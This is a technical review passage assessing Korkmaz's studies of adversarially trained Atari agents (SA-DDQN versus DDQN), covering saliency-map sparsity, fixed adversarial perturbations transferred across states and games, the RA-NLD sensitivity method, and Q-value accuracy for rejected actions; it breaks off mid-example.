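| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
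| Pong | 49.8 | 1.95 | 2,480 | 4 |

The effective count falls by a factor of about 7 in Freeway and about 650 in Pong. Squaring makes the change look larger than Korkmaz's ratios do, but the direction is the same in every game.

HMAP's ratios are between 83.9 and 84.0 for every game and both policies, so its maps are almost uniform, as the high baseline would make them. Korkmaz prefers KMAP because it tracks changes in the decision, whereas the probabilities can shift without changing the decision. That is a good reason, but the baseline is a separate problem, and subtracting it might make HMAP much more informative.

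### Why the entropy results disagree

Korkmaz's other measure of concentration is the entropy of the softmax of the whole map, which is low when a few pixels have most of the weight. The maximum is $\ln 7{,}056 = 8.86$. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives another effective number of pixels, shown here in brackets.

| Game | Entropy of KMAP, DDQN | Entropy of KMAP, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|
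| Freeway | 8.83 (6,828) | 0.08 (1.1) |
| BankHeist | 0.006 (1.0) | practically 0 (1.0) |
| RoadRunner | 1.23 (3.4) | 0.70 (2.0) |
| Pong | 8.86 (7,055) | 8.57 (5,249) |

The entropy is lower for SA-DDQN in every game, which seems to confirm the sparsity result, but the two measures can give very different estimates of the number of effective pixels in the same map. For vanilla DDQN in BankHeist, the estimate is 1,475 from the ratio and one from the entropy. For SA-DDQN in Pong, it is four from the ratio and more than 5,000 from the entropy.

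The likely reason is that the softmax depends on the size of the pixel values as well as their pattern. Suppose ten pixels are 0.1 and the rest are zero. Since $e^{0.1}$ is only 1.1, the softmax gives every pixel nearly the same weight, and the entropy is 8.86. Multiplying the map by 100 raises the ten pixels to 10. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, they now hold 97% of the weight, and the entropy falls to 2.6. The ratio gives ten effective pixels in both cases.

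Q-values have different scales in different games, and adding up more states also makes the entries larger. SA-DDQN's penalty widens the action gap, so a change of action tends to produce a larger entry on its map than on vanilla DDQN's, which alone could lower the entropy. HMAP shows how misleading the entropy can be. For SA-DDQN in BankHeist, its ratio implies a practically uniform map, with 7,056 effective pixels, while its entropy of 0.54 implies fewer than two. The ratio is better for comparing the two policies.

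### Robustness alone can make the map sparse

KMAP's entries are zero unless the action changes, so a policy that rarely changes its action will have few non-zero entries, even if it uses information from the whole screen.

To see how much this could matter, imagine two policies for which every pixel is equally likely to change the action and every change has the same value. If setting pixels to zero changes the action $N$ times in total, with the changes scattered at random, the effective number of pixels is about

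$$\frac{N}{1 + N/7{,}056}.$$

With 3,820 action changes, this gives about 2,480 effective pixels, as for vanilla DDQN in Pong, and with four changes it gives four, as for SA-DDQN. Neither hypothetical policy is more sensitive to some pixels than to others, and the two differ only in how often their actions change. The Pong result is therefore compatible with a policy that became more robust without depending more selectively on particular pixels.

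The patterns in the other games are some evidence against pure chance, because scattered changes would not line up in a column or a grid. One could separate the two explanations by randomly sampling as many of the vanilla policy's changes as SA-DDQN has and recomputing the ratio. If SA-DDQN's map were still sparser, its sensitivity really would be more concentrated. Korkmaz doesn't report how many changes there were.

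### Setting a pixel to zero is a large change

Setting a mid-grey pixel to zero changes it by 0.5, about 128 times SA-DDQN's training budget of 1/255, and setting a white pixel to zero changes it by 255 times the budget. A certificate doesn't cover changes this large. Setting a black pixel to zero doesn't change it, so KMAP gives it a zero even if brightening it would change the action.

Changing a single pixel by a large amount can sharply reduce an ordinary policy's score. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested such attacks on policies trained with DQN, PPO and two other methods on six Atari games. For each attacked frame, a genetic algorithm used at most 400 queries to the policy to search for a pixel and a new brightness that would change the action. In Breakout, changing one pixel cut the score by more than half for all four methods. Changing one pixel in an average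 of six of the roughly 535 frames in a game reduced the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7.

This fits KMAP's finding that many single pixels can change a vanilla policy's action. It also shows a limit of KMAP, which tries only black, while Qu and colleagues could choose any brightness. So an effective count of four in Pong doesn't mean SA-DDQN would withstand a one-pixel attack everywhere else. Qu and colleagues did not test adversarially trained policies, and running their attack on SA-DDQN would complement KMAP.

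A policy can even become more vulnerable to single-pixel changes as it becomes more robust within the budget. Suppose the top action leads by 0.3 and the lead is a weighted sum of pixels. One policy spreads its weights over 1,000 pixels and another concentrates them on four:

| Policy | Weights | Most that changing every pixel by 1/255 can remove | Most that setting one mid-grey pixel to zero can remove |
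|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,000 pixels at 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Concentrated | 4 pixels at 10 | 0.16 | 5.0 |

The attack within the budget changes the spread-out policy's action, but setting a single pixel to mid-grey cannot. The concentrated policy keeps its action under the same attack, but can change it if any one of its four pixels is set to mid-grey. KMAP would therefore show no bright spots for the spread-out policy and up to four for the concentrated one.

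### Why a limit on each pixel favours few pixels

Research on image classifiers suggests that adversarial training does push networks towards the concentrated kind of solution. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed a classifier with a single layer of weights $w$. When the attacker may move every input by $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ is

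$$g\big(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y \langle w, x \rangle\big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ charges for every weight in proportion to its size. A weight is worth keeping only if the feature helps by more than the attacker can take away. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, a feature whose average link to the label is 0.01 tends to lose its weight, while one with a link of 0.1 tends to keep it. Chalasani and colleagues also found sparser saliency maps in deep classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, often with little loss of accuracy.

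The effect seems to depend on how the budget limits the attacker. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the limit on each pixel. They analysed a close variant of adversarial training for two-layer networks, as the data and network grow and the budget shrinks. This variant selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that balances low complexity against a small average $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Penalties of this kind tend to set many entries to zero. Limiting the total Euclidean length of the perturbation leads instead to a penalty on $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, which does not favour gradients concentrated on a few pixels.

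Experiments by Lunk and colleagues agree with this. They trained deep classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with five runs per setting, and measured sparsity with a rescaled version of the ratio Korkmaz used. Larger budgets per pixel gave sparser gradients, but adversarial training with a Euclidean budget did not make gradients sparser.

SA-DDQN's training also limits how much each pixel can change, which could partly explain why its KMAP is sparse. The evidence for this is indirect, because a gradient describes how tiny input changes affect a classifier, while KMAP records changes in a policy's action after one large input change. Training SA-DDQN with a Euclidean budget and computing its KMAP again would test the explanation. If the agent remained highly robust but its KMAP were no longer sparse, robustness alone could not explain the original sparsity.

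### Does adversarial training create new non-robust features?

The first part of Korkmaz's claim, that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features, is plausible. It agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account of image classifiers and with the shrinking weights in Chalasani and colleagues' analysis. The number of sensitive pixels also fell, as one would expect if SA-DDQN no longer relied on many weak cues.

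The second part is harder to support. The RoadRunner column suggests that some pixels can change SA-DDQN's action but not vanilla DDQN's. If both KMAPs use the same states, a pixel that appears on only one of them is a real difference in response. If each policy was mapped on its own games, the pixels could differ because the agents went through different parts of the level. The sensitive pixels might also be elsewhere after a second vanilla training run. Comparing several policies of each kind on a shared set of states would address both problems.

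Even a difference that remained after this comparison would not show a new non-robust feature, because KMAP doesn't measure whether a feature is useful for the task, and the change it makes to the pixel isn't small. If SA-DDQN responds strongly when the fuel gauge turns black but not when its pixels change by 1/255, the gauge would count as a robust feature within the perturbation budget used in training. In the conclusion, Korkmaz omits the word "non-robust" and claims only that adversarial training builds sensitivity to new features, which is closer to what the maps can show.

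Inferring features from a pixel map is risky in general. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) explains that saliency methods intervene on pixels, while researchers usually make claims about meaningful features, such as a ball or a gauge, which they infer from the map and the agent's behaviour. The network may not treat a black patch in a fuel gauge as an empty tank, because the patch may not resemble anything that occurs in the game. One could test whether the BankHeist policies use the fuel level by changing it in the game itself and seeing whether the actions change.

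### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a saliency comparison of vanilla and adversarially trained policies for the same game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically make saliency maps for one trained agent in a few states and interpret them by eye. Korkmaz's numerical measures improve on this, but they still compare individual policies. *Attention Trajectories* also describes a 2021 study in which PPO agents' saliency in Atari games moved closer to where people look as training progressed. Two policies at different stages of learning could therefore have different maps even without adversarial training.

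Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) ran the closest related experiment in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*. They trained PPO policies and blurred parts of the image to map which areas mattered to them. They then trained a new policy to copy the original policy's actions, while penalising its gradients on the areas marked unimportant so that it would depend less on them. They tried this in Breakout, a driving simulator and a small grid world where a red agent must fetch a green object.

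In the grid world, the original policy's gradient maps averaged a total of 56 on the agent and the target and 278 on empty squares. The new policy's totals were 73 and 0. The new policy also kept much more of its reward under four kinds of attack in the grid world and the driving simulator. Copying the original policy without the gradient penalty helped only slightly. Xing and colleagues did not use adversarial training, but their result shows that a policy can become more robust while concentrating its sensitivity on task-relevant objects. Robustness therefore does not necessarily cause the separation that Korkmaz describes in Freeway.

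Studies of image classifiers mostly find that adversarial training makes saliency maps follow the shapes and outlines of objects more closely. Lunk and colleagues review earlier studies with this result. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found only a slight improvement by eye from adversarial training, and a much clearer one from a direct penalty on the classifier's gradients. If SA-DDQN's sensitivity does shift away from relevant objects, policies differ from classifiers in an important way.

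A measure from *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, could help settle this. It covers one patch of the image at a time, records how much the agent's action changes, and calculates the share of the total change that falls on the task's target. *ARB4WM* applied the measure to four agents in a simple reaching task, with and without an attack, but it used only one frame and did not compare vanilla with adversarial training. In Freeway, the equivalent would be the share of the KMAP total that falls on the chicken and the cars, averaged over several training runs. Korkmaz's hypothesis predicts a lower share for SA-DDQN than for DDQN.

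## Do weak directions persist across states and across training methods?

An attacker can ruin a vanilla Atari agent's whole game by computing a perturbation for a single frame and adding it, unchanged, to every frame. Some of these perturbations also lower the score of SA-DDQN, which is adversarially trained. From this, Korkmaz concluded in 2022 that vanilla and adversarially trained policies share the same weak directions. In 2024, Korkmaz mapped the pixels to which each policy is most sensitive and found that SA-DDQN's were in different places from the vanilla agent's. Both measurements can be right, because a perturbation can hurt a policy without pointing along its weakest direction.

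### What makes a direction weak

A direction is a pattern of brightening and darkening across the observation, whatever its strength. Let $R(\delta)$ be the expected reward when an attacker adds $\delta$ to every observation. Korkmaz calls $v$ a high-sensitivity direction if, for some step size $\kappa$,

$$R(\kappa v) \ll R(0) \quad \text{but} \quad R(\kappa r) \approx R(0),$$

where $r$ is a random direction of the same length as $v$. The definition uses reward because a changed action may do no harm. It puts no number on "much less" or "about equal", so whether a direction qualifies is a matter of degree.

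Korkmaz proved that such directions exist for a linear policy, which gives each action $a$ the score $\langle w_a, s \rangle$ and takes the highest-scoring action. Adding $\kappa v$ to the observation changes each action's score by $\kappa \langle w_a, v \rangle$, which is the same in every state.

Suppose the frame has 7,056 pixels, the weight vectors of "left" and "right" have length 1 and are at right angles, and left's score is 0.5 higher than right's. A step of 0.6 along right's weight vector raises right's score by 0.6 and doesn't change left's, so right now scores higher. The same step has this effect in every other state where left leads by less than 0.6. A random step of the same length typically changes each score by only $0.6/\sqrt{7{,}056} \approx 0.007$, because a random direction in 7,056 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given one.

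So if a policy network is even roughly linear, its weak directions should persist across states.

### One perturbation for a whole game

To test this, Korkmaz computed a minimal perturbation in one randomly chosen state, scaled it to length $\kappa$, and added it to every state of another episode. Korkmaz then repeated the test with a perturbation from a different game. For comparison, the agents also played with a new perturbation in each state and with Gaussian noise of length $\kappa$.

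The table gives the normalised drops for vanilla DDQN, averaged over ten episodes. In each pair, the first number is for an elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini–Wagner that favours changing fewer pixels, and the second is for Carlini–Wagner itself.

| Game | New perturbation in each state | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, another game | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.08 |
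| RoadRunner | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.05 |

With the elastic-net attack, a single perturbation does far more damage than noise in all six games. The Carlini–Wagner results are less consistent. In JamesBond, a perturbation from the same game does no more damage than noise, and in three games a perturbation from another game has no effect. A direction that is the shortest way to change the action in one state may therefore not matter in others.

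A fixed perturbation can do more harm than a new one for each state. In JamesBond, the fixed perturbation keeps pushing the agent towards action 12, which stops it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The state-by-state attack causes a different wrong action each time, which does little damage. In CrazyClimber, the agent gets stuck in one state and keeps choosing the same action, when almost any other would free it.

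Korkmaz also counted how many of the changed decisions went to one particular action. The share was 71% in CrazyClimber, 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% went to the two actions that move the player directly left. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so an even spread would have given those two 11%. (CrazyClimber's share is probably inflated, since an agent stuck in one state repeats the same mistake over and over.)

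Korkmaz infers from these shifts that the policies use non-robust features. In the linear policy, however, any fixed perturbation adds the most to some action's score, and decisions shift towards that action whether or not the underlying weights help the agent play the game.

### Other groups' fixed perturbations

Independent work supports the claim that weak directions persist across states. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway with precomputed perturbations. They recorded one episode and kept the states in which the agent's choice seemed to matter most. They went through these states in turn, and wherever the current perturbation failed to change the action, they added the smallest extra change that would and cut the result back to the allowed size.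 They stopped once the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the states, or after a maximum number of passes.

With a budget of 0.004, about 1/255, the strongest fixed perturbation cut the score by more than half for all nine agents. At 0.01, all the attacks completely destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise never caused a significant drop.

A related attack, CopyCAT, computes one fixed perturbation for each action the attacker might want. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), CopyCAT chooses each perturbation to maximise the average probability of the target action over a set of recorded observations. The attacker can then add that perturbation to any later observation with no further computation. In JamesBond, Korkmaz accidentally found a perturbation that also pushes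 many states towards one action.

Weak directions persist partly because of the games. Tekgul and Marchal also tried a cruder method, which averages the gradients over some recorded states and takes the sign. It worked about as well as one of their more refined methods on Atari agents, but it fooled an ImageNet photograph classifier on at most 30% of images, against 78% for the refined kind. They attribute its success in Atari to the games being predictable and varying little between episodes. Frames with the same background and few objects will tend to have similar gradients.

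Agents with a different design can be harder to attack this way. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and carries a memory from frame to frame. A fixed perturbation like Tekgul and Marchal's lowered its Pong score only from 21 to 18, although the budget of 24/255 was more than nine times the 0.01 that ruined the DQN agent's score.

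DreamerV3 has a weakness that persists across frames, but exploiting it takes more than one direction. Wang and colleagues collected 600 perturbations that lowered the agent's own value estimate and extracted the 32 directions that best summarised them, out of 12,288 possible dimensions. In each new frame, the attacker then searched only for the best mixture of those 32. In a walking task, this cut the reward by 26%, compared with 7% for the same search among 32 random directions. In Pong, the 32-direction attack lowered the score to 3. The averages come from only five episodes, and none of the agents had adversarial training.

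### Vanilla perturbations against SA-DDQN

Korkmaz next computed perturbations on vanilla DDQN and added them to the observations of SA-DDQN. The drops were:

| SA-DDQN agent | Noise | Vanilla perturbation, same game | Vanilla perturbation, another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the other game was CrazyClimber. An attacker could therefore prepare the perturbation on their own vanilla policy, perhaps even one for a different game, without access to the SA-DDQN agent.

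Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies have the "exact same" high-sensitivity directions as vanilla ones, and that these directions come from non-robust features in the games. The performance drops are too large to be due to chance, but they are not enough to establish either conclusion.

The size of the perturbations is a serious problem. Korkmaz chose $\kappa$ so that noise of that length would be harmless, and gives no value for it. Noise spreads its length over the whole frame, while the elastic-net attack concentrates it. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 1/255 gives a length of $84/255 = 0.33$. Put the same length into 100 pixels and each changes by 0.033, more than eight times SA-DDQN's training budget. (Korkmaz doesn't say which attack produced the SA-DDQN results, or whether $\kappa$ was the same as for vanilla DDQN.)

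Tekgul and Marchal's tests suggest that size matters a great deal. They downloaded the SA-DDQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released and computed fixed perturbations on those agents directly. Their Freeway agent has a clean score of 30, which matches the convex version. The scores below are for a single perturbation, the same in every frame, at three per-pixel budgets:

| Agent | No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
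|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN, Pong | 21.0 | -19.8 | -20.0 | -20.0 |
| SA-DDQN, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | -20.6 | -20.6 |
| Vanilla DQN, Freeway | 34.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| SA-DDQN, Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 21.1 |

SA-DDQN lost nothing at 0.01, which is already two and a half times its training budget. In Pong it then lost nearly everything at 0.02. So SA-DDQN does have weak directions that persist across states, but in these two games they matter only well outside the budget. (Tekgul and Marchal report no random-noise control for SA-DDQN at 0.02 or 0.05, so these directions don't strictly meet Korkmaz's definition yet.)

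If a perturbation made for the SA-DDQN agent had no effect in Pong at 0.01, one made for a vanilla agent is unlikely to affect the SA-DDQN agent at that size. Korkmaz's Pong perturbation caused a drop of 1.00, so it very probably changed some pixels by more than 0.01, unless Korkmaz's agent was less robust than the released one.

That undermines the claim about shared non-robust features, because a feature that stays intact under every perturbation within the training budget is robust by SA-DDQN's standard. The transfer tests show that disturbing the feature does harm, but not that the feature is useful for playing.

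The transfer between games raises a further doubt, because it isn't obvious what useful feature Pong and CrazyClimber would share. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post about the 2022 paper, Korkmaz reports no correlation between how similar two games look and how much damage a perturbation does when moved from one to the other. Korkmaz reads the transfer as a sign that different games contain related non-robust features. It could also come from the network design, if the convolutional filters in most Atari agents respond strongly to certain textures regardless of the game.

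In Pong, a perturbation that Korkmaz computed on one variant of DDQN gave a drop of 1.00 on that variant and on three others. But the variants have much in common, and vanilla Pong agents collapsed under nearly every perturbation Korkmaz tried.

Gaussian noise is also a weak control because it has no structure, whereas a perturbation from a trained network may contain lines or patches that would disturb almost any policy. A stronger control would be to flip the CrazyClimber perturbation upside down before adding it to Pong. The flipped perturbation would keep its length, sparsity and much of its texture, but lose its alignment with anything the Pong agent had learned at particular screen positions. If it did as much damage as the original, the transfer would be little evidence of shared features.

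Korkmaz tested transfer only from vanilla DDQN to SA-DDQN, not the reverse. If the two agents had the same weak directions, perturbations computed on SA-DDQN should work about as well on vanilla DDQN as those computed on vanilla DDQN itself.

### How RA-NLD finds a common direction

A perturbation from one random state may not be typical of the policy. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) instead presents a method for finding the single direction that best summarises a policy's sensitivity over many states, called RA-NLD (Robustness Analysis via Non-Lipschitz Directions). "Non-Lipschitz" refers loosely to directions in which the output changes very fast.

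The first step measures the sensitivity in one state. Let $a^*$ be the top action in state $s$, and turn the Q-values into probabilities $\pi$ with a softmax at temperature $T$. If the agent sees $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$J(s,\hat{s}) = -\log \pi(\hat{s}, a^*) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(\hat{s},a)/T} - \frac{Q(\hat{s},a^*)}{T}.$$

It rises as $a^*$ becomes less likely. Its gradient with respect to $\hat{s}$, taken at the clean observation, is

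$$g(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{a \ne a^*} \pi(s,a)\,\big[\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla Q(s,a^*)\big].$$

Each bracketed term is the direction that most quickly raises another action relative to the top one, and the sum gives more weight to the more likely actions.

The next step combines the gradients from $n$ states. Simply averaging them could hide a weakness. If brightening a pixel helps "up" in one state and "down" in another, the gradients could be $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, which average to zero even though both states are sensitive to that pixel. RA-NLD avoids this by squaring. It looks for the direction $z$ of length 1 that maximises

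$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \langle z, g_i \rangle^2 = z^\top \mathcal{L} z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top.$$

The answer is the eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}$ with the largest eigenvalue, as in principal component analysis (without subtracting the mean).

Take an observation with only two pixels and three states with gradients $(3,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&\tfrac{1}{3}\end{pmatrix}.$$

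The direction $(1,0)$ scores 6 and $(0,1)$ scores 1/3. A diagonal direction, with equal parts of both, scores about 3.2. The leading eigenvector is $(1,0)$, so the RA-NLD map would show the first pixel bright and the second dark. For an Atari agent, the eigenvector has one entry per input value, so it can be drawn as a game frame.

Wang and colleagues calculated their 32 directions in the same way, but used perturbations instead of gradients. They needed all 32, whereas RA-NLD keeps only one direction. In the two-pixel example, the leading direction accounts for 95% of the total squared gradient. The 2024 paper doesn't report this share for Atari policies, so the map could show most of a policy's sensitivity or only a small part of it.

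Squaring also lets a few states dominate the sum. If nine states have the gradient $(0,1)$ and a tenth has $(4,0)$, the squares sum to 16 for the first pixel and 9 for the second. The map would show only the first pixel, although nine of the ten states are sensitive to the second.

### Have SA-DDQN's sensitive pixels moved?

Korkmaz computed these maps for vanilla DDQN and SA-DDQN in RoadRunner, BankHeist, Pong and Freeway. SA-DDQN's sensitivity is much more concentrated, and its bright areas are in different places from vanilla DDQN's. Korkmaz's earlier pixel-zeroing maps also showed more concentrated sensitivity for SA-DDQN, although they measured the effect of a much larger change.

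The Fourier spectrum of SA-DDQN's direction is also more even, and its large values stretch along a different axis from vanilla DDQN's. Both differences may partly follow from the direction's pattern in the image. A pattern confined to one pixel has equal energy at every frequency, and in general the more tightly a pattern is packed in the image, the more its spectrum spreads out. A map with a few small bright areas should therefore have a fairly even spectrum. The change of orientation could reflect a change in the shape of the bright areas, since a vertical line in an image gives a horizontal line in its spectrum.

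Korkmaz judges the move to new places by eye, although the paper contains a measure that would suit the comparison. The feature correlation quotient takes one set of states, with gradients $g_i$ and leading direction $z$, and asks how much of its sensitivity a direction $z'$ borrowed from another set captures by comparison:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\sum_i \langle z', g_i \rangle^2}{\sum_i \langle z, g_i \rangle^2}.$$

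The ratio is 1 if the borrowed direction does as well as the set's own direction. In the two-pixel example, borrowing $(0,1)$ would give a ratio of $\tfrac{1}{3}/6 \approx 0.06$.

Korkmaz used the quotient to compare states with and without disturbances, but not to compare vanilla DDQN with SA-DDQN. For two separate sets of unaltered games, the quotient was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. In Pong, the leading direction from one set of games captured only about half as much sensitivity in another set as that set's own direction did. Some of the difference between the Pong maps could therefore come from variation between sets of games. Freeway's direction is very stable, so a shift in the bright areas of its maps is much more convincing evidence that the training method matters, although a second vanilla training run might have shifted them too.

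### Are the swings in sensitivity real?

The 2024 paper also plots the squared length of the gradient, $\|g(s)\|^2$, from state to state in RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, SA-DDQN's values vary far more than vanilla DDQN's, which mostly stay close to their mean. Korkmaz calls SA-DDQN's variation "extreme instability". The abstract claims that robust training leads to dramatically larger oscillations in general, but the body of the paper claims this only for these two games.

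The plotted values are standardised, so they show how each policy varies around its own typical level. A policy that is usually very insensitive but occasionally of average sensitivity would show large variation. The paper gives no formula for the standardisation, but the usual method, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, would give both policies a variance of 1. The higher variance Korkmaz reports must therefore depend on some other scaling.

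There is also a simple reason to expect the swings. With only two actions, the length of the gradient is

$$\|g(s)\| = \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}} \cdot \|\nabla Q(s,b) - \nabla Q(s,a^*)\|,$$

where $b$ is the rival action and $\Delta$ is the action gap. The middle factor shrinks quickly as the gap grows, and SA-DDQN's penalty widens the gap wherever it can.

Suppose that small changes to the observation move the Q-values equally fast in every state for both policies, so that the last factor is always 1, and set $T = 1$, as the paper's algorithm does. The two policies differ only in their action gaps over ten states:

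| Policy | Action gaps | $\lVert g \rVert^2$ | Relative to the policy's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.1 in five states, 0.3 in five | 0.23 and 0.18 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Robust | 3 in nine states, 0.1 in one | 0.002 and 0.23 | 0.1 and 9.2 |

The robust policy's plot would have a spike nine times its mean, while the vanilla policy's would look almost flat. Yet the robust policy is never easier to attack than the vanilla one. In nine of the ten states, its action is at least ten times harder to change, and in the tenth it is as vulnerable as the vanilla policy is in half of the states.

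SA-DDQN's certificates make "extreme instability" doubtful, especially for Freeway. Zhang and colleagues' convex agent had a certificate for every action in that game. If Korkmaz used that version, the spikes occurred in states where no perturbation within the budget could change the action. In RoadRunner, the convex agent had certificates for under half of its actions, so a mix of secure and vulnerable states is more plausible.

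The unevenness also affects the maps, because RA-NLD weights each state by its squared gradient. In the robust policy's case, the one vulnerable state supplies 92% of the total, so the map would almost entirely reflect that state. SA-DDQN's tightly concentrated sensitivity could come partly from its map summarising a handful of states, while vanilla DDQN's map summarises hundreds.

One could separate the action gap from the rest by recording, for each state and each rival action $b$,

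$$\frac{Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,b)}{\|\nabla Q(s,a^*) - \nabla Q(s,b)\|}.$$

This estimates the length of the shortest perturbation that would make the policy prefer $b$, assuming the network is roughly linear nearby. Tekgul and Marchal's attack uses the same estimate to build its fixed perturbations. The estimate is a distance, unlike the standardised gradient, so its smallest value in each state would be directly comparable between vanilla DDQN and SA-DDQN. If SA-DDQN had more states with very short distances, Korkmaz's claim of instability would hold.

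### Can the directions be shared if the locations differ?

Taken literally, the 2022 claim that vanilla DDQN and SA-DDQN have exactly the same high-sensitivity directions conflicts with the 2024 claim that their sensitive locations are disjoint, but the measurements behind the claims don't conflict because they measure different things. The transfer test adds a perturbation of a fixed, possibly large size and measures how much reward the agent loses, while RA-NLD finds the direction in which an infinitesimal change most affects the agent's choice of action.

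Suppose that SA-DDQN's top action leads by 0.3 and that moving a distance of 1 along its most sensitive direction reduces the lead by 1. A perturbation taken from vanilla DDQN has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, which means that only 9% of its squared length lies along it. The rest falls on pixels that SA-DDQN ignores. The perturbations would then have these effects:

| Direction of the perturbation | Lead removed by a step of 1.2 | Length needed to change the action |
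|---|---|---|
| SA-DDQN's own | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Borrowed from vanilla DDQN | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Random, in 7,056 dimensions | about 0.014 | about 25 |

A step of 1.2 in the borrowed direction changes the action and a random step of the same size doesn't, so the borrowed direction would pass Korkmaz's transfer test if the change of action reduced the reward enough. The two policies' maps could still have their bright areas in completely different places, because a direction can pass the test with only a small overlap between the policies' sensitivities if the perturbation is large enough.

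Some overlap would not be surprising, because both policies have learned the same game, usually with similar networks, and Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DDQN without its penalty for the first quarter of its steps. It is still unknown how much of vanilla DDQN's weakness remains after the rest of training. The borrowed perturbation in the table needs to be more than three times as long as SA-DDQN's own. Korkmaz's results are for a single unstated length, so they could fit either that case or one where the directions nearly coincide. Measuring the drop at several lengths, for both vanilla DDQN's perturbations and SA-DDQN's own, would show how closely the directions match.

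## How accurately does the policy value the actions it rejects?

When an agent has to take its second-ranked action, the adversarially trained SA-DDQN loses more of its score than vanilla DDQN does. *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) concluded from this that adversarial training makes the Q-values of rejected actions less accurate. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) provided stronger evidence by showing that an adversarially trained agent can lose more by taking its second-ranked action than its lowest-ranked one. However, nobody appears to have compared the Q-values of rejected actions with the rewards that follow them.

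An agent that always takes the action it values most can get a perfect score even if its values for the other actions are badly wrong. Those values matter when a jammed joint or a safety rule blocks the top action and the agent falls back on the next one. They also matter if someone trains the agent further on a changed task. If a rejected action is now the best one, an agent that valued it far too low will need more experience before it switches.

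People may also read Q-values as a measure of risk, since a small action gap suggests that a mistake would be cheap. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, describe an earlier method, RARARL, that treats disagreement between several Q-networks as a sign of danger. (KMAP's pixel values are differences between Q-values too, so it inherits any errors in them.)

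### Forcing the second choice

In the 2021 experiment, Korkmaz ran trained DDQN and SA-DDQN agents on Atari games and replaced the top-ranked action with the second-ranked one in a chosen share of states, without altering the observations. Korkmaz raised this share in steps, averaged the scores over ten episodes and calculated the normalised drop in score.

Both agents lost more of their score as they took their second-choice action in a larger share of states, and SA-DDQN lost more than vanilla DDQN. The difference was especially clear in BankHeist, where the vanilla agent's drop never exceeded 0.55, even when the share was large. A drop of 0.55 would leave about 590 points for an agent with a clean score of 1,308, like the vanilla agent that Zhang and colleagues trained.

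Korkmaz's proposed explanation is that SA-DDQN's training emphasizes keeping the top action ranked first more than computing accurate values. Korkmaz also suggested that this emphasis could make the Q-values too high, a problem Q-learning had long before adversarial training.

### How a wider action gap distorts the values

SA-DDQN's penalty acts on the top action and the highest-valued alternative. Suppose the ordinary loss alone would give "left" a Q-value of 5.0, "stay" 4.9 and "right" 4.7. The penalty has a weight of 0.01, and the agent takes each rejected action on one visit in 50.

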